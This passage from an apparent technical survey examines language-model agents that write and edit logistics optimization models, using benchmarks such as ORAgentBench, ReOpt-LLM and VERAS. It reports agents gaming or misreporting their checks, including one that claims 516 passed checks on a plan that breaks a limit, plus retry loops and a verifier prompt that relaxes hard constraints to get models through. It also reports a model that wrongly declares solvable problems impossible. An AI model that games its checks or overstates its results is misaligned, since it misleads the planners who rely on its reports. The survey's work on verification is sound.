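On the large problems, two of the three systems usually had not produced a plan when time ran out. ORLM nearly always produced one, but its routes were almost three times as long as the reference routes.

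Bad formal models are only part of the explanation. Jiang and colleagues also ran Gurobi on a standard textbook formulation, and its average gap after about 11 seconds was 35.09%. That formulation has a separate variable for every vehicle on every possible journey. If five identical vans swap routes, the plan stays the same in practice, but the formulation can represent it as up to 120 different solutions. Unless the solver detects this symmetry, it wastes a lot of time on equivalent solutions.

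A specialized routing heuristic found better routes than the language models or the exact solver. It beat the reference solutions by 0.19%, which was possible because they came from another heuristic and had not been proven optimal. The gaps in this comparison are therefore measured from a very good plan, not from a dual bound.

Eleven seconds is a realistic limit when a van has broken down and the driver is waiting, but a company that plans tomorrow's routes tonight can give the solver hours, as well as the quick routes as a starting solution. The trained model ran on a server with an Nvidia H100, an expensive data-center chip, and the first round of training for job-shop scheduling alone took about 65 hours.

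### Claims that no plan exists

Every task in ConstraintBench has a solution, but real dispatchers' requests sometimes have none. In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to either give a solution or declare that none exists. They tested it on fitting a problem onto a quantum chip and on coloring a network with three colors so that no two neighbors share a color. The coloring problem is like assigning deliveries to three time slots so that conflicting deliveries never share a slot.

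Without special training, GPT-5.2 nearly always answered that no coloring existed. It was correct on 99.8% of the unsolvable networks but recognized only 5.9% of the solvable ones. A dispatcher who relied on it would turn down work the fleet could handle.

With eight attempts, the trained model recognized 95.8% of the solvable networks but found a valid coloring for only 6.8% of them. On the chip problem, it recognized all the solvable cases and solved 23.4%. A local search that started from its faulty solutions solved 91.4% of the solvable chip problems within 30 seconds, compared with 87.2% from the standard starting point.

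The model's answer that a problem has no solution includes nothing a checker could test. Wang and colleagues, however, had proofs for the unsolvable chip problems in their training data. Some came from simple counting, such as when a problem needs more connections than the chip has. A dispatcher can likewise compare the total weight of the orders with the capacity of the fleet. If the orders weigh more, no plan can carry them all in one trip, and the dispatcher needs no solver to prove it.

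For comparison, Wang and colleagues gave Gurobi 60 seconds per problem on formal models that a language model had written. Gurobi proved infeasibility in 17.2% of the unsolvable cases, while the trained model identified 99.8% of them. However, the trained model predicted infeasibility without proving it, whereas Gurobi's results were proofs about the formal models it received. The trained model's accuracy on unsolvable cases fell to 75.6% on chip problems from a different distribution than its training data.

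## Agents that change a logistics model written by experts

Many companies already have a planning model that experts wrote and tested, and need an agent only to make small changes to it. A planner types "close the Leeds depot for a week", the agent turns the sentence into an edit to the model, and the solver finds a new plan. Most of the model stays the same, so much less needs checking than when an agent writes a whole model.

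### OptiGuide and what-if questions

Microsoft built OptiGuide, an early system of this kind, for its cloud business, where Gurobi recalculates every hour which servers go to which data centers. Before OptiGuide, answering one what-if question took more than three operators and an engineer on call.

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) explains the design using the example of a coffee company. A user asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2. GPT-4 writes a line of code that sets this shipment to zero, and a safeguard program checks the code. Gurobi then solves the changed model, and GPT-4 explains the new plan and its cost.

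OptiGuide's tests covered five planning problems, with questions grouped in sets of usually 10 to 30 variants. GPT-4 passed a set only if it answered every question in it correctly. It passed 93% of the sets when its prompt included ten solved examples from the same set, at most 84% when the examples came from other sets, and 59% with no examples. Some of the faulty code ran without errors but did the wrong thing, for instance because it matched the wrong name. Some requests were also ambiguous. For example, docking an order "fifteen days earlier" could mean fifteen days before today, before the planned date or before the deadline.

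For the coffee question, Li and colleagues also accept as correct an edit that leaves the route open but raises its unit cost to 10 billion. Both edits give the same plan as long as the roastery can get its beans elsewhere. If it can't, the model with the constraint has no solution, while the model with the high cost still has one, which ships the beans along that route. The total cost is then so large that the default optimality gap is far too loose, as with other large penalties.

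*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) reports that planners were using the system in production by 2025. A typical question was how the cost would change if a certain warehouse closed for a week. Accuracy was around 90%, and the system saved planners an estimated 23% of the time they spent investigating such decisions. Planners compared the modified plan with the existing one but didn't carry it out, so a wrong answer could mislead them but couldn't dispatch trucks. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also describe updating the working plan this way, for example when a storm closes a factory. They say they had no tools yet to validate a complete model written by a language model.

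### ReOpt-LLM's patches

*Democratizing Large-Scale Re-Optimization with LLM-Guided Model Patches* (Ye, Deza and colleagues, 2026) presents ReOpt-LLM, a system that produces new plans meant for people to carry out. It keeps the experts' model as named groups of variables, constraints, costs and data. The language model proposes patches to this model instead of writing code. Each patch specifies an operation, a target, the affected items and the new value.

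The 13 operations can change data, limits, coefficients and costs, add variables, constraints and objective terms, and remove whole groups of constraints. The format makes edits easy to read but doesn't rule out dangerous ones.

A request goes through four steps:

1. The language model reads the request and a description of the model, and proposes one or more patches.
2. An ordinary program translates names into the model's own labels, such as "Plant 1" into P1.
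3. The language model chooses a way to speed up the search, such as starting from the old plan.
4. Gurobi solves the patched model.

If a step fails, the system sends the error back to the language model, which gets one more attempt in the tests.

### One request, from sentence to plan

Ye and colleagues use a small example with two plants and three customers. The table gives the shipping cost per unit:

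| | Customer 1 needs 12 | Customer 2 needs 15 | Customer 3 needs 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 has 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Plant 2 has 45 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

In the cheapest plan, Plant 1 supplies customer 1 and Plant 2 supplies the others, for a total of 162. The user then writes that Plant 1 is going into urgent maintenance for two days and "cannot ship anything". The language model proposes a single patch, which sets the supply of P1 to 0. If x₁₁, x₁₂ and x₁₃ are Plant 1's shipments to the three customers, the constraint

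x₁₁ + x₁₂ + x₁₃ ≤ 20 becomes x₁₁ + x₁₂ + x₁₃ ≤ 0

Shipments can't be negative, so all three must be zero. Plant 2 takes over customer 1 at 5 per unit instead of 4, and the cost rises to 174. No cheaper plan exists, because every unit now has to come from Plant 2 at a fixed price.

The patch doesn't specify that the closure lasts two days, because the example has only one time period. In ReOpt-LLM's general procedure, a successful patch becomes part of the model that the next request changes, so Plant 1 would stay closed on the third day unless somebody restored its 20 units. In the tests of *RobustOPT* (2026), a system for planning under uncertainty, each request instead listed every change so far to the original model, so a user could end a temporary change by leaving it out of the next request. All 16 revised versions passed independent checks of feasibility and objective value.

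In another request, customer 3 orders 10 extra units. The patch contains "+10" instead of the new total, so the language model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. The resulting plan costs 192. Ye and colleagues tested the two requests separately, but together they would have no solution, because the customers would need 55 units and Plant 2 has 45. The right response would be to tell the user that 10 units can't be delivered. However, ReOpt-LLM treats an infeasible model as a failed attempt and has the language model write another patch. The language model is instructed to preserve the user's intent, but if the original patch was correct, only a patch with looser constraints can succeed.

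### Tests at a phosphate port and a university

Ye and colleagues tested ReOpt-LLM on production and shipping schedules for the company OCP's phosphate site in Morocco. The largest model had about 948,000 variables, and Gurobi had five minutes per run. They also tested it on final exam schedules at Cornell University, with an hour per run. For each problem, they combined five schedules with six kinds of request, such as a delayed ship, a broken production unit or a slower conveyor. They compared ReOpt-LLM with an agent that edited code directly. A run succeeded if the edit matched a reference edit and the solver found a plan that satisfied the request.

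| Language model | Port: patches | Port: code | Exams: patches | Exams: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| gpt-4.1 | 28 or 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| gpt-5 | 28 or 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The two uncertain entries reflect a disagreement between the paper's text and its table.

In 81 of the 90 port runs with direct code editing, the solver still returned a feasible plan, but for the wrong problem. All three language models scored zero in these runs, which is surprisingly low for requests as simple as stopping loading for a day, so the setup or the scoring may have contributed. The exam results are probably a fairer comparison, and patches were far more reliable there too.

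Patches can also be wrong without causing an error. All 11 of gpt-4.1-mini's failures on the exam schedules were valid patches for which Gurobi found a feasible schedule. ReOpt-LLM doesn't separately check whether a patch means what the user meant. If the language model proposes several patches, the system keeps the one with the lowest objective value, which favors the loosest reading of the request. If the language model had also proposed halving Plant 1's supply, the resulting plan would have cost 164. The system would have chosen it over the correct plan, which costs 174, unless another check rejected it. The researchers could recognize such errors because they had reference edits, which new requests in daily use don't come with.

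For the exam schedules, the system's instructions also specified the form of the patch for each kind of request in the test, so gpt-5's perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would handle requests that nobody anticipated.

A plan with a small optimality gap can still leave most shipments unfulfilled. In one port run, after a customer increased an order, the new plan fulfilled only 7 of 58 shipments, with a gap of 3.65%. On the same schedule, a plan that accounted for a broken production unit fulfilled 49 of 58, with a gap of 25.96%. The gap is calculated from the model's internal objective, not the number of shipments fulfilled, so an agent that reported only the gap would make the plan that fulfilled fewer shipments look better.

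### Asking the user when a request is unclear

*Foundation Models for Logistics Operations* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for planning cargo flights, which asks for clarification when a user's request is unclear. The agent sorts requests into three types: Query (look something up), Update (change the database) and Plan (solve a planning problem).

A program trained on 400 labeled examples places requests of the same type close together, and another 200 examples are used to calibrate its confidence. The program measures how far a new request lies from the center of the nearest group. If 60 calibration requests lie within that distance of the center and 57 of them belong to the group's type, the confidence is 57/60, or 95%. When the confidence is below a threshold, the agent asks the user a question, such as whether to minimize cost or time.

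Yang and colleagues then refined a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, on 100 examples. On 200 test requests, the refined model was 96% accurate, compared with 73% without refinement. They measure accuracy only over requests that pass the threshold, so doubtful requests that trigger a question don't count against the agent.

"Certified" here covers only the type of request. If a user asks the agent to close Leeds and it closes Leicester instead, it has still identified the type correctly. Yang and colleagues leave machine-checkable certificates for the plans themselves to future work.

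Even for the type, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The confidence figure is an average over all requests within the measured distance, although the paper describes it as a lower limit on the probability of being right. The new request lies at the edge of that region, where mistakes are probably more common. Rewording a request can also raise the confidence while changing the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a vague request about a blocked route between airports 1 and 5 scored 0.607. A more explicit version scored 0.722 but closed only the route from 1 to 5, leaving the return route open.

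The evidence that conversation itself helps is better. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, had language models play 436 parents, principals and officials who wanted to change school start times. The agent found a schedule that fully satisfied the simulated user in 65.1% of conversations, compared with 16.7% when it could reply only once. Telling the users to share everything at the start raised the one-reply figure to only 26.3%, because many preferences emerged only after users saw a proposed schedule.

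### What each kind of edit preserves

If an agent adds a constraint and changes nothing else, the new model is a restriction of the core model, so any plan that is infeasible in the core model is still infeasible. Any lower bound on the core model's cost also remains valid. Setting Plant 1's supply to zero has the same effect as adding a constraint, and 162 is still a correct, though loose, lower bound.

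*EvoOpt-LLM* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a system that adds business rules to production models, stating that the added constraints "only restrict the feasible region". But two of its five kinds of rule allow interrupting production and splitting a delivery. An added constraint cannot allow something the old model forbids, so if that model requires a single delivery, somebody has to change or delete the requirement.

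The argument also doesn't show that the agent has carried out the request. If a user asks to close Leeds and the agent adds a constraint that closes Leicester instead, the constraint preserves every rule in the core model, but the trucks will still drive to Leeds.

New variables need particular care. Suppose an agent adds a variable for hired vans, and the core model limits the number of vans at the loading dock. That limit doesn't count the hired vans, so the plan can overfill the dock without violating any constraint.

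A constraint that an agent leaves unchanged normally still works as tested, but it can become wrong if it contains a number that depends on data the agent changes. For example, the 1,000 in the earlier warehouse constraint x ≤ 1,000y is the warehouse's capacity. If the agent raises the capacity to 1,500 elsewhere in the model, this constraint still limits shipments to 1,000, and the solver may reject the best plan.

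Deleting or loosening a constraint removes the protection entirely. In a sample response in *OptiRepair* (2026), an agent finds that a capacity of 20 conflicts with a demand of 45 and raises the capacity to 50. This is a good repair if the 20 was a typing error, but not if it is the building's actual capacity. In one of Drossman and colleagues' conversations, an agent that edited code suggested letting some schools go without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the agent removed the requirement for one school. Another agent, limited to four fixed tools, could not remove that requirement. It satisfied users in 65.1% of conversations, compared with 54.8% for the agent that edited code.

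### Which edits need a person?

These arguments suggest a rule for approving edits. It is an inference, and none of the systems described here applies it.

| Edit to the core model | Can it admit a forbidden plan? | Is the old lower bound still valid? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constraint on existing variables | No | Yes | Automatic |
| Change data so that limits only get tighter | No | Yes | Automatic |
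| Change data in any other way | Possibly | Not necessarily | Person |
| Delete a constraint | Yes | Not necessarily | Person |
| Change the objective | No | Not necessarily | Person |
| Add variables | Possibly | Not necessarily | Person |

A changed objective doesn't make a forbidden plan feasible, but it changes what "optimal" means, so somebody has to confirm the new priorities.

*ORPilot* (2026) proposes sorting requests into data changes and structural changes. This helps in deciding how to make an edit, but not whether the edit is safe, because it doesn't separate edits that tighten the model from edits that loosen it. For example, capping each supplier's share of purchases at 40% is a structural change that only tightens the model, while raising a warehouse's capacity is a data change that loosens it.

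An ordinary program can check whether an edit only tightens the model. When no variable can be negative, a constraint with an upper limit is at least as tight as before if its limit hasn't risen and none of its coefficients has fallen. The program has to compare every constraint, because one number can appear in several of them. For example, reducing a depot's capacity also loosens a rule that the depot must be at least half full. Scaling down a negative limit loosens a constraint too. Some models write "ship at least 100 units" as −x ≤ −100. An agent that multiplies all limits by 0.8 to represent a slower conveyor would turn this into −x ≤ −80 and lower the minimum to 80. ReOpt-LLM can label a request "tighten" or "relax", but the language model writes that label, so the program still has to compare the constraints.

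The program should compare the edited model with the experts' core model, not with the latest version. Closing the Leeds depot for a week then passes automatically if it only reduces limits, and so does reopening it, because that restores a value the experts tested. The planner who requested the change still has to confirm that the edit names the right depot and dates before anyone carries out the plan.

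## ORAgentBench and VERAS: agents that write both the plan and its checks

A company without a tested planning model has nothing to compare an agent's edits with. The agent has to read the rules and the data, write the formal model, solve it, and check the result itself. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) tested 14 combinations of language model and agent software on 107 tasks of this kind. Almost half come from research papers on planning problems, and the rest come from an older benchmark, real operations and public data.

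For each task, the agent receives a written brief, several data files and a template for its answer. It works in a sealed environment with Python and SCIP but no internet. It has 45 minutes to write a formal model, program it, and produce a plan and a log of its own checks. The finished program must then solve the task from scratch within five minutes. Eight of the tasks arrive in stages. After each stage, the agent learns of new events but must keep its earlier commitments, and one infeasible stage fails the whole task.

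A separate program scores the plan, much as in ConstraintBench, and the agent never sees that program. Li and colleagues used an agent to help write these evaluators, and human reviewers then reviewed each one. The evaluators could therefore also contain misreadings, though probably fewer than an agent makes in 45 minutes.

### How the evaluator scores a plan

A plan that breaks any hard rule scores zero. For a feasible plan with cost O, the evaluator uses the cost R of a verified reference plan and a valid lower bound B:

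quality = ½ × (1 + (R − O)/(R − B)), limited to the range from 0 to 1

A plan that costs as much as the reference scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. A plan passes if it scores above 0.4. If the reference costs €10,000 and the bound is €9,900, the plan has to cost less than €10,020. With a bound of €9,000, anything under €10,200 passes. The pass mark is therefore strictest on tasks where the reference is known to be nearly optimal, and a plan can fail there for costing 0.2% more than the reference. If a task has no usable bound, or if the bound practically equals the reference, the evaluator applies a tolerance to the reference cost instead.

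GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, did best, passing 38 tasks (35.51%), including 7 of the 34 hard ones. Its plans were feasible on 57% of all tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 37 tasks. Both models date from early 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

### Where the agents went wrong

Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by the first stage that went wrong. In 54.8% of them, that stage was modeling, where a better solver would not have helped. Other attempts produced a feasible plan that was too expensive, or ran out of time without saving one. Transportation was among the hardest of the eight fields.

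Luck also played a large part. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted every task three times and passed an average of 29 per run. It passed 47 tasks at least once, but only 14 all three times. A reliable check that picked out the good plans from three runs could therefore raise its pass rate from 27% to 44%.

The agents' own checks were often unreliable. In one task, a 3D-printing company had to deliver at least a minimum share of every order. GPT-5.4's optimization model allowed the company to reject orders, and its checking program accepted zero as a valid quantity. The resulting plan left out three orders and reported a profit of 12,306. A correct plan from DeepSeek V4 Pro earned 11,688, so anyone choosing by reported profit would have picked the invalid plan.

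In a task with daily production limits, GPT-5.4 reported that its plan passed 516 checks, but the plan exceeded Tuesday's limit for chicken. The plan's claimed objective value was also higher than a proven upper bound for any valid plan. A planner with that bound would have known that something was wrong, even without knowing which rule was missing.

Another task concerned a container shipping line. Bookings that left on or before day 8 could no longer change. DeepSeek V4 Flash stated this rule correctly, but its program protected only departures before day 8, and the new plan cancelled two bookings that left on day 8. The program also put customs inspections on the wrong days, so it did not detect that Singapore would have to inspect 21 container units on a day with a limit of 20. The agent's check used the same wrong dates and found no errors.

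### Newer models and real clients

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer models on 31 tasks from consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total. The agents received the clients' original material, with identifying details removed, and could question a simulated client. Hidden programs checked the plans and compared them with the human experts' solutions that the clients had accepted.

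The share of feasible deliveries ranged from 45.16% for Tencent's Hy3 to 88.39% for xAI's Grok 4.6. Feasible deliveries averaged between 97% and 101% of the expert score, depending on the model. With infeasible deliveries counted as zero, Grok 4.6 had the best result, at 86.55% of the expert score. About 86% of its shortfall came from infeasible deliveries. These models did much better than those in ORAgentBench, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the agents had up to 12 hours instead of 45 minutes.

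Depending on the model, agents asked the client 87% to 98% of their questions before writing any solver code. Between 11% and 37% of these early questions led to a confirmed fix for a specific problem. For Tencent's Hy4 preview, 71% of the questions it asked when it had a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks led to such a fix. There were few of these late questions, and agents presumably ask them when they already know that something is wrong. Still, the client is the only source of information in this setup that doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the task.

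Six of the 31 tasks, all on bike sharing, also set rules for how the agent should produce its plan, such as which uncertain scenarios to consider. A program that checks only the plan can't fully verify that the agent followed these rules, so human experts also reviewed the results.

*ORThought* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests a system in which one agent writes the optimization model and another runs and repairs the code. The tests mainly used GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now outdated language model. The system found the correct optimal value in 46.01% of attempts on the paper's set of 92 logistics problems, but in only 21.43% on the 14 routing problems. Constraints caused more errors than any other part of the optimization model, and the agent wrote them incorrectly more often than it left them out.

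The second agent repairs a program only if the program fails to run. Programs failed to run on 31 problems, and the agent got 25 of them working. Of those 25, 11 gave the correct optimum, and the other 14 ran without an error message but did not reach it. Yang and colleagues call a wrong model that runs normally a "silent failure", and their system has no step to detect one.

### One robotic scope in two operating rooms

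*VERAS* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) takes a failure from ORAgentBench as its main example. A hospital has to fit 36 surgeries into 12 operating-room sessions. Some need a robotic scope, and the hospital has only one.

According to Li and colleagues, the agent in this case was Claude Opus 4.6. Its optimization model limited how often surgeons could use each kind of equipment per day and allowed for cleaning time between uses in the same room, but it had no rule against two rooms using the same equipment at once. SCIP reported an optimal schedule with a gap of 0.00%. On day 3 of that schedule, surgeries S023 and S024 both started at minute 15 in different rooms, and both needed the scope. The agent's own check went through the sessions one at a time and found no errors.

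Let s be the start time of a surgery, d its length, and t the time needed to prepare the scope for its next use. For any two surgeries i and j that need the scope on the same day, the missing rule is:

sᵢ + dᵢ + t ≤ sⱼ or sⱼ + dⱼ + t ≤ sᵢ

When both surgeries start at minute 15, neither inequality can hold. A mixed-integer program usually needs a yes-or-no variable for each pair of surgeries to record which comes first. A daily limit looks like the same rule but is much easier to write, because it takes just one constraint. A depot with two loading bays and one forklift could run into the same problem.

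### Why a perfect solver cannot detect the error

The solver receives only the constraints in the model, and the schedule satisfies all of them. Exact arithmetic and certificates don't help, because they are based on the same incomplete model. As in the van example with the missing rule, the lower bound can still be valid even when the plan is unusable.

A better solver can even make things worse. Suppose the model omits a rule, and the cheapest schedule that obeys the rule costs more than the cheapest one the model allows. Then every schedule that is optimal in the model breaks the rule. A solver that always finds the optimum will therefore never return a usable schedule, while a weaker one that stops early might.

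The agent's check could have caught the error only if it had contained the rule. Ma and colleagues call this a correlated specification error, meaning that the program and its check share the same omission or misreading. Suppose an agent overlooks a rule in 20% of its models and in 20% of its checks. If these mistakes were independent, the rule would be missing from both in only 4% of cases. If the agent writes the check from the same understanding as the model, the figure is close to 20%. Adding more checks based on that understanding doesn't lower it, so an agent can pass 516 of its own checks and still break a rule.

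### VERAS, step by step

VERAS is software that runs around an ordinary coding agent. The agent writes a program and produces a plan, and VERAS then works through these steps:

1. A structural review confirms that the plan has the required files, fields, data types and records.
2. Ordinary programs, which Ma and colleagues call deterministic observers, test the plan against rules reconstructed from the task and its data. They report which rule the plan breaks, which decisions are involved and, where possible, by how much. They also record which kinds of rule they cover.
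3. If the plan looks usable but the observers don't cover every rule, a second agent reviews it in a fresh context, without the first agent's earlier reasoning. It can read the task, the data, the plan and the observers' reports, but it can't edit anything. Its job is to find a counterexample, meaning a specific rule and the records that break it.
4. When the first agent revises its program, VERAS repeats the first two steps on the new plan. If the revision makes the format or the detected violations worse, VERAS discards it and restores the previous version.

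VERAS repairs known errors first, then asks for the review, and spends any remaining time on lowering the cost.

The record of coverage lets a reviewer distinguish "no violations" from "not checked". In an air-taxi task, an observer examined 33 aircraft timelines for early departures, short turnarounds, overlapping flights and jumps in location. It found none, and its record shows that it tested only those four things. In the surgery task, an observer that checked each room separately would leave shared equipment on the list of unchecked rules, and the reviewer could start there. This works only if shared equipment was already on the list.

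The reviewer uses the same language model as the first agent, so it may misread a sentence in the same way. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fresh context doesn't remove biases built into the model. The last step protects only the rules that the observers test, so a revision can fix a violation of one rule and break another rule that no observer covers. VERAS can also accept a revision that raises the cost.

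### What VERAS gained

Ma and colleagues ran VERAS with GPT-5.4 on all 107 tasks and compared it with the published result for the same model in Codex. Li and colleagues had given Codex four sets of general instructions on optimization, and they also reported a run without them:

| Setup with GPT-5.4 | Feasible | Passed | Hard tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with instructions | 0.57 | 38 (35.51%) | 7 of 34 |
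| Codex without instructions | 0.57 | 42 (39.25%) | 6 of 34 |
| VERAS | 0.67 | 46 (42.99%) | 12 of 34 |

VERAS passed eight more tasks than the version of Codex that Ma and colleagues chose for comparison, but only four more than Codex without the instructions. It produced feasible plans for 72 tasks, compared with 61 for each version of Codex, but about a third of the tasks still ended without one. Each row reports a single run, and agents' results vary a lot from run to run.

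Ma and colleagues acknowledge two further problems. They took the Codex results from the earlier publication rather than rerunning it. The time limits were similar, but VERAS does extra reviews and revisions, so the two systems may have used different amounts of computation. They also studied failures on ORAgentBench tasks while developing VERAS, so they describe its score as performance on a development benchmark. The score doesn't show how well VERAS would do on tasks it wasn't designed around.

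The logs partly show where the gain came from. Across 117 task stages, VERAS repaired the format of a plan 15 times and reduced a detected constraint violation only three times. It called the reviewer on 103 of the 107 tasks. Of six hard tasks, VERAS passed five with all its components, three without the observers, and none without the reviewer.

This comparison is weak evidence for the reviewer. The five passes come from the original run, which passed only about a third of all hard tasks, so it had done unusually well on these six. A new run of the full system might also have passed fewer. In a separate test on data-center traffic, a second run of VERAS produced a peak load 41% higher than the first run's and worse than plain Codex's.

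### Retrying until the check passes

Many agents try again when a check rejects their plan. This works well if the check is perfect, but if it accepts some wrong plans, the result depends heavily on how good the agent was to begin with.

Let p be the probability that a new plan is valid. Suppose the check accepts every valid plan and accepts a wrong one with probability a. One attempt can end in three ways:

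- The plan is valid and passes, with probability p.
- The plan is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)a.
- The plan is wrong and the check rejects it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − a). The agent tries again.

If every attempt has the same probabilities, retrying doesn't change the ratio between the first two outcomes. The share of wrong plans among those accepted is:

(1 − p)a / (p + (1 − p)a)

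With a check that misses one wrong plan in ten, so that a = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Valid plans, p | Average attempts until one passes | Wrong plans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.5 | 5% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 19% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 47% |
| 5% | 6.9 | 66% |
| 0% | 10 | 100% |

The best model in ConstraintBench produced feasible plans 65% of the time, and this check would work quite well with that model. Three of the other models produced feasible plans only 10% of the time on vehicle routing. With one of those, almost half of the routes accepted by the same check would break a rule. The last row describes a request that no plan can satisfy. The agent should report this, but if it keeps trying, it will eventually get a plan accepted.

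If only 5% of new plans are valid, the check could miss no more than about one wrong plan in 360 to keep wrong plans below 5% of those accepted. Adding a second check that also misses 10% of wrong plans, independently of the first, would reduce that share from 66% to 16%. If the second check had the same omissions as the first, the share would stay at 66%.

Needing many attempts can be a sign that the plan that finally passes is wrong. Suppose half of a company's tasks are easy, with p = 0.65, half are hard, with p = 0.05, and nobody knows in advance which. Of the plans that pass at the first attempt, 16% are wrong, compared with 61% of those that pass only at the fifth, because by then the task is almost certainly a hard one. A dispatcher should therefore see how many drafts the check rejected before it passed the current plan.

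The formula is probably too optimistic for real agents. It treats *a* as the same for every wrong plan, but in the surgery task the check would have passed any schedule whose only fault was a double-booked scope. An agent also uses the error messages from one attempt to improve the next. It removes the errors that the check can find and has no reason to fix the others, so wrong plans become more likely to pass with each round. Training a model against an imperfect verifier can amplify the verifier's errors in a similar way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows this mathematically, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows it in experiments.

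### A verifier that becomes more lenient

A system can also loosen its own check when it gets stuck. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of agents for engineering problems, including scheduling and routing. One agent writes the model, and another, the Verifier, compares it with the original problem before the solver runs. According to the paper's main text, the Verifier is strict and disallows "arbitrary deletion or modification of fundamental hard constraints".

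The instructions printed in the appendix are much more lenient. The Verifier should pass a model by default unless it contains a "catastrophic" error, such as an objective optimized in the wrong direction, a missing basic law like the balance of supply and demand, or a missing decision-maker in a problem with several. It should also accept certain deviations, including "Relaxing/removing constraints to solve infeasible problems", which the instructions describe as a positive compromise that deserves encouragement.

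To avoid endless loops, the system also lowers the standard after repeated failures. After more than five failed verifications in a row, it instructs the Verifier to relax its standards. After more than eight, it instructs the Verifier to be even more lenient and reject a model only for fundamental errors. But a long series of rejections is a sign that valid models are rare, which is when a check that passes wrong models does the most damage. If p is 5% and the share of wrong models that pass rises from 10% to 30%, the share of accepted models that are wrong rises from 66% to 85%.

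The paper's results don't show damage on that scale. Zhou and colleagues tested EngiAgent on 53 problems with three language models. They judged feasibility separately from the Verifier, using numerical checks that human experts confirmed. Only four of about 105 numerical solutions were infeasible. Feasibility also fell sharply when they removed the Verifier, so even a lenient check was better than none. But they counted a solution as infeasible only if it broke one of the essential constraints that experts had listed for each problem. The Verifier's instructions protect much the same kind of constraint, so these tests are weaker evidence about ordinary business rules, such as a ban on carrying food with cleaning fluid.

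## Testing a generated model by changing its numbers

An agent that misreads a task can repeat the mistake when it checks its own work. Optimization theory allows a different check, because it limits how a correct model's optimal cost can change when a number in the task changes. For example, if a bigger van makes the best plan more expensive, the model is wrong, and we can tell this without having the correct model. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, by Haifeng Li and Mo Hai, turns this idea into a set of tests that a solver can run.

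### Why matching the optimal value is weak evidence

Most benchmarks count a generated model as correct if its optimal value matches a stored answer. A dispatcher has no stored answer for tomorrow's deliveries, so they can't use this test.

Even when the right optimal value is known, matching it is a poor test of a model. A routing model needs a rule against subtours, which are loops of customers that never pass through the depot. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which a model without this rule still has the right optimal value, because the rule happens not to matter for those customers. Li and Hai measured how common such matches are by introducing single errors into correct models. Of the 5,545 faulty models, 1,321 (23.8%) kept the right optimal value.

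The stored answers can be wrong too. NL4OPT, a widely used set of word problems, comes with official formal models and answers. For 18 of 207 test problems, solving the official model does not give the official answer, whether or not the variables are restricted to whole numbers.

### Six kinds of test

Li and Hai call each number in a task description a slot. The text gives each slot a role, such as a capacity, a requirement, a cost or a rate (the amount of a resource that one unit uses). In the van example, the limit of 10 is a capacity, the weights are rates and the courier prices are costs. A test changes one or more slots, solves the model again and compares the results with what the roles imply.

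| Test | Change | What a correct model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Give the van more capacity | Cost the same or less |
| Curvature | Add capacity in equal steps, with orders divisible | Save no more at each step than at the one before |
| Crush | Set an indispensable capacity to zero | Have no solution |
| Prohibitive price | Make an activity extremely expensive | Cost the same as if the activity were banned |
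| Zero demand | Set every requirement to zero | Cost nothing |
| Exchange | Swap all the numbers of two interchangeable orders | Cost the same |

The direction test is the simplest. The correct van model passes it because its cost falls as the capacity rises. Raising the courier price or an order's weight must also never lower the cost.

The curvature test applies to the relaxation, where the solver may split orders. For capacities of 9, 10 and 11, the middle cost must not exceed the average of the other two. The relaxed costs are €49.60, €44.80 and €40, so the middle cost equals the average and passes. With whole orders, the test would give false alarms. If the company forbids carrying orders 2 and 3 together, the correct costs are €54, €48 and €40, and €48 is above the average of €47.

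The earlier example, in which two plants supply 45 units, shows how the crush test works. Plant 1 can supply only 20, so closing Plant 2 must make the model infeasible. If the solver still finds a plan, the model doesn't enforce Plant 2's limit. Closing Plant 1 can't show whether the model enforces Plant 1's limit, because Plant 2 can supply everybody.

The prohibitive-price test can find a forgotten cost. Suppose the agent leaves order 1's courier price out of the van model. The solver then assigns order 1 to the courier for free and returns a total of €16, however high the price is set. Banning the courier for order 1 raises the total to €48. The model fails the test because the two totals should be equal.

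The zero-demand test applies when all of the task's costs are avoidable. If all demand is set to zero and the solver still returns a cost of €200, the model contains a constant that doesn't belong, or it is maximizing the cost.

The exchange test can find a wrong unit. Suppose the model multiplies order 1's weight by ten, so 6 becomes 60. The best load is still orders 2 and 3, at €46, so the optimal value is right. Now swap the weights and prices of orders 1 and 2. This only relabels the orders, so the cost should stay at €46. But order 1's new weight of 5 becomes 50 in the model, so order 1 no longer fits and the model's optimal cost is €48.

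Li and Hai also test properties that hold for any mixed-integer program, such as the rule that deleting a constraint can't make the optimum worse. These tests catch programs that misreport the solver's results, but a wrong model passes them as easily as a right one.

### A failed test is a proof, a passed one is not

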